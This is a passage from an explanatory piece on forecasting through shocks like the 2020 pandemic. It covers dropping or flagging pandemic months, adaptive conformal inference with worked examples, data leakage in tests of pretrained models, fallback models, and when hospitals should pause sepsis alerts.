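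Lenza and Primiceri assumed a fading rate because their data ended in May, too early to show how fast conditions would calm down. Their working paper says that dropping the pandemic months "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), makes the weaker and more defensible claim that dropping them "may underestimate" it.

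In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2024) dropped the crisis months and otherwise left their 11-series model unchanged. Its forecasts were poor in the second quarter of 2020, but later ones were about as good as the median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters. This supports dropping those months if the aim is a good central forecast. A comparison with a median can't show whether the model's ranges were wide enough, so the result doesn't conflict with Lenza and Primiceri's warning.

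A forecaster can also keep the pandemic months but mark them as one-off events. *Pandemic Priors* adds a separate term for each of these months, which absorbs some or all of that month's unusual movement. If the terms absorb everything, the result is the same as dropping the months. The paper finds that the best setting ignores most, but not all, of the signal from the pandemic. Prophet, an open-source forecasting program from Meta, can similarly treat a lockdown as a holiday that happens only once.

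### A garden centre after a lost April

Suppose a garden centre sells 100 plants in an average month and more in April. In four normal years, it sold 110, 112, 108 and 110 plants in April. In April 2020 it was closed for most of the month and sold 30. Here is what each treatment implies for April 2021:

| Treatment of April 2020 | Forecast for April 2021 | Seasonal effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
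| Ordinary month | 94 | −6 | 36 |
| Dropped | 110 | +10 | 1.6 |
| Kept with larger errors | 110 | +10 | About 6 |
| One-off event | 110 | +10 | 1.6 |

The standard deviation measures how far sales typically differ from the forecast, but it leaves out the added uncertainty from estimating an average from so few years. In the row for larger errors, s is assumed to be 40 in April 2020, and the part of it above 1 shrinks by 20% a month, leaving s at about 3.7 a year later.

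Treating April 2020 as an ordinary month makes the model forecast low sales for the busiest part of spring. Even if one April in five had a lockdown, which would make the forecast of 94 a correct average, sales in any given April would be close to 110 or close to 30, so an order for 94 plants would be wrong every time.

Dropping the month and marking it as an event give the same forecast, but marking it also gives an estimate of the lockdown's effect, −80 plants. If the government announces another lockdown, the garden centre can include that effect and forecast 30. The estimate comes from a single lockdown, so it could easily be wrong for a shorter one or one in which garden centres stay open.

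The standard deviation of 1.6 is suitable only if life is back to normal by April 2021. If suppliers are still short of plants and customers are still unwell, the wider range is more realistic. All three treatments also assume that customers will return to their old habits. If people took up gardening in lockdown and April sales settle at 150, each treatment will forecast 110, and the garden centre will need newer data to detect the change.

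Setting months aside also works only if the records include the same months from other years. By the spring of 2021, a garden centre that opened in June 2019 has only April 2020 as a record of that month. If it sets that April aside, it would have to use another store's seasonal pattern.

### Ranges that widen after a miss

Unlike these treatments, adaptive conformal inference does not need someone to decide which months were unusual. It builds on conformal inference, which uses past errors to put a range around a forecast. If 90 of a grocer's last 100 forecasts were within 20 punnets of actual sales, the forecast plus or minus 20 should contain tomorrow's sales about 90% of the time, as long as tomorrow is like the past.

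Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the width after every outcome. The update rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target share of misses, such as 0.1, and αₜ is the share used to set the range on day t. The term errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of each step. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next range, while a hit raises αₜ slightly and allows a narrower one.

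Suppose the grocer forecasts 100 punnets every day. Of the last 100 errors, 90 were no larger than 20, 95 were no larger than 28 and 99 were no larger than 45. Demand then jumps. With a step size of 0.05, the rule works like this:

| Day | αₜ | Range | Demand | Inside? | αₜ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 80–120 | 150 | No | 0.100 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 72–128 | 150 | No | 0.055 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.010 |
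| 3 | 0.010 | 55–145 | 140 | Yes | 0.010 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.015 |

By day 3 the range contains the outcome, so the grocer has a more accurate idea of the uncertainty. But the method doesn't correct the forecast, which is still 100.

Gibbs and Candès prove a guarantee that holds for any data, including data from a shock. Over T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

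The experiments used a step size of 0.005. With a target of 0.1, the share of misses over T predictions is then guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target. This guarantees nothing for the first 181 predictions, since the share of misses can never be more than 1 away from the target. After 1,810 daily predictions, or about five years, it guarantees a share of misses between 0 and 0.2.

The guarantee also doesn't restrict when the misses happen. In a year of daily forecasts, 36 misses in a row at the start of a lockdown and none for the rest of the year would meet the 90% target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data.

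A long run of misses is quite possible with a step size of 0.005, because each miss lowers αₜ by only 0.0045. If the new errors are larger than any in the grocer's records, and the records stay the same, αₜ falls below zero only after 23 misses in a row. The method then makes the range infinite. It eventually settles into a cycle of nine infinite ranges followed by one miss, which gives exactly 90% coverage but doesn't help the grocer decide how many strawberries to order. Adding the new errors to the records, as Gibbs and Candès do in their stock-market test, lets a finite range become wide enough to cover errors of that size.

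Larger steps react faster but make the ranges less stable. With a step size of 0.128, a single miss takes αₜ from 0.1 to below zero. In their follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès run eight copies of the method with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and give more weight to copies that have done well recently. In simulations with sudden jumps, their method adapted sooner than a rival that gave old and recent results similar weight.

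They also respond to other researchers' criticism that the method may reach its target only because ranges that are too narrow and too wide cancel out. If so, misses should be too rare when αₜ is small and too common when it is large. On stock-market data, coverage was close to 90% at most values of αₜ, which is good evidence that cancellation was not the main reason the method succeeded there.

### How well adaptive ranges did on real shocks

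Gibbs and Candès tested the original method on the volatility of share prices. In the 2008 financial crisis, ranges with a fixed level failed badly for Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, while coverage of the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90%. The paper's main comparison exaggerates how often the fixed method fails, because it uses four of the 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them. The adaptive method did well on all 12.

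They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, predicting Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties in order from the eastern time zone to Hawaii. The fixed ranges contained the actual vote total less often when the count moved to a new time zone. The adaptive ranges again contained it close to 90% of the time.

The follow-up study tested week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 case numbers in US counties. In the four large urban counties that the paper shows, the share of outcomes within the adaptive ranges stayed near the target through several waves. With fixed ranges, that share varied widely in some counties and was consistently off target in others.

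These results are averages over 500 trading days, 300 counties or 200 days. A run of 23 missed forecasts would lower coverage over 500 days by less than five percentage points. The tests show that the method recovers, but not how it performs in the first few weeks of a shock, when people need it most.

The method also needs each outcome before it can adjust, so the bank that waits a year for its outcomes would still be using the range from before the recession. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes to later work.

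### Large pretrained models

Developers train a foundation model on large and varied data so that other people can adapt it to their own tasks. Guo and colleagues suggest foundation models as an alternative to robust training because these models had performed well under several kinds of distribution shift outside medicine. For a forecasting model trained on sales from many countries, the training data might already include something like a lockdown.

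Models trained on broad data are hard to backtest. If a researcher tests a model on the French lockdown of March 2020, and the model was trained on public electricity data up to 2023, its training data may already include French demand during the lockdown. Removing the French data is not enough, because Italian and Spanish demand fell in the same weeks. This problem is called leakage. Information from the test period gets into the training data and makes the model look more accurate than it would be in live use.

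The safest test uses only data from after all training and tuning of the model had ended. A researcher can also look for a jump in the errors at that date. Suppose the model's error is 2% just before it and 3% just after. The later months might be harder to predict, and the researcher can check this by running a simple seasonal forecast on both periods. If that forecast's error also rises by half, the later months were probably harder. If its error stays the same, leakage of test data into training is a likely explanation, because ordinary ageing of the model would usually raise the error more gradually.

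Testing on a company's unpublished sales records reduces the risk of leakage but doesn't remove it, because the model could have been trained on a competitor's toilet paper sales for March 2020.

Guan and colleagues warn that a language model without recent updates can miss a new disease or apply outdated medical guidelines. An update can also change answers that used to be right. They cite a study in which researchers gave GPT-4, a 2023 language model, the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and 25.5% of its answers changed.

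The 25.5% figure alone doesn't show how much the model had changed, because a language model can give different answers to the same question on the same day. The researchers would need to repeat the questions immediately as a comparison. If 20% of the answers changed within an hour, most of the 25.5% would be ordinary variation. A hospital that relies on such a model should run this check whenever the supplier releases a new version.

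### Simpler models and human correction

If a repair isn't ready, a simpler option is to stop retraining and keep using an older version of the model. In a July 2020 version of their paper, Schorfheide and Song found that a model fitted to data up to the end of 2019 gave more stable and reasonable forecasts than one they kept refitting on the newest months. But they judged the forecasts reasonable before they knew the outcome. Their model implied a long-lasting fall in economic activity, and the economy then rebounded sharply in the third quarter.

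A much simpler model can do well. A projection from old CDC figures beat Google Flu Trends, and a constant forecast of 2% growth came close to the New York Fed's revised Nowcast. A simple fallback is most useful when it doesn't depend on the input that failed. If the weather feed breaks, a grocer can forecast from last week's sales, but that rule would do badly after a week of stockpiling. Running the fallback alongside the main model in normal times shows how much accuracy the grocer would lose by switching.

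The evidence on human correction is mixed. EDF's experts corrected their electricity forecasts by hand in the first weeks of lockdown, but nobody has published how much the corrections helped. Managers at Zillow allegedly raised the algorithm's offers, which may have made the losses worse. Kagerbauer and colleagues recommend that doctors review predictions critically when conditions change, but their study did not test whether this improves the predictions.

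A company can measure the benefit of managers' changes to forecasts if it saves both the model's number and the manager's. Suppose the model forecasts 100 punnets, a manager changes this to 140 and the store sells 130. The manager has cut the error from 30 to 10. After a few hundred such cases, the company will know whether its managers improve the forecasts and for which products or weeks they make them worse.

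### When to switch a model off

Whether to switch off an alert depends on what people would do without it. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the outdated model found 6 of the 11 patients with sepsis in 2017–19 and raised 32 false alarms. If staff would have missed all six patients without the alerts, the alerts were worth having as long as finding one patient mattered more than avoiding about five false alarms, which few hospitals would dispute.

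But nurses also notice sick patients without the alerts. If they would have found four of the six in time anyway, the alerts helped only two patients, with 16 false alarms for each. The hospital should switch the alerts off if nurses would have found all six in time.

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020. The published figures don't show how many patients with sepsis staff would have found without the alerts, so they can't show whether the pause was the right decision. A hospital could find out by comparing how quickly patients with sepsis got treatment before and after the pause, although a new disease arriving in the same weeks would make the comparison less reliable.

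A hospital that switches off a model's alerts can keep calculating the scores without showing them to staff, as the Michigan researchers did when they tested their infection model. It can then compare the hidden scores with what happens to patients and turn the alerts back on when the model is accurate enough to be useful.
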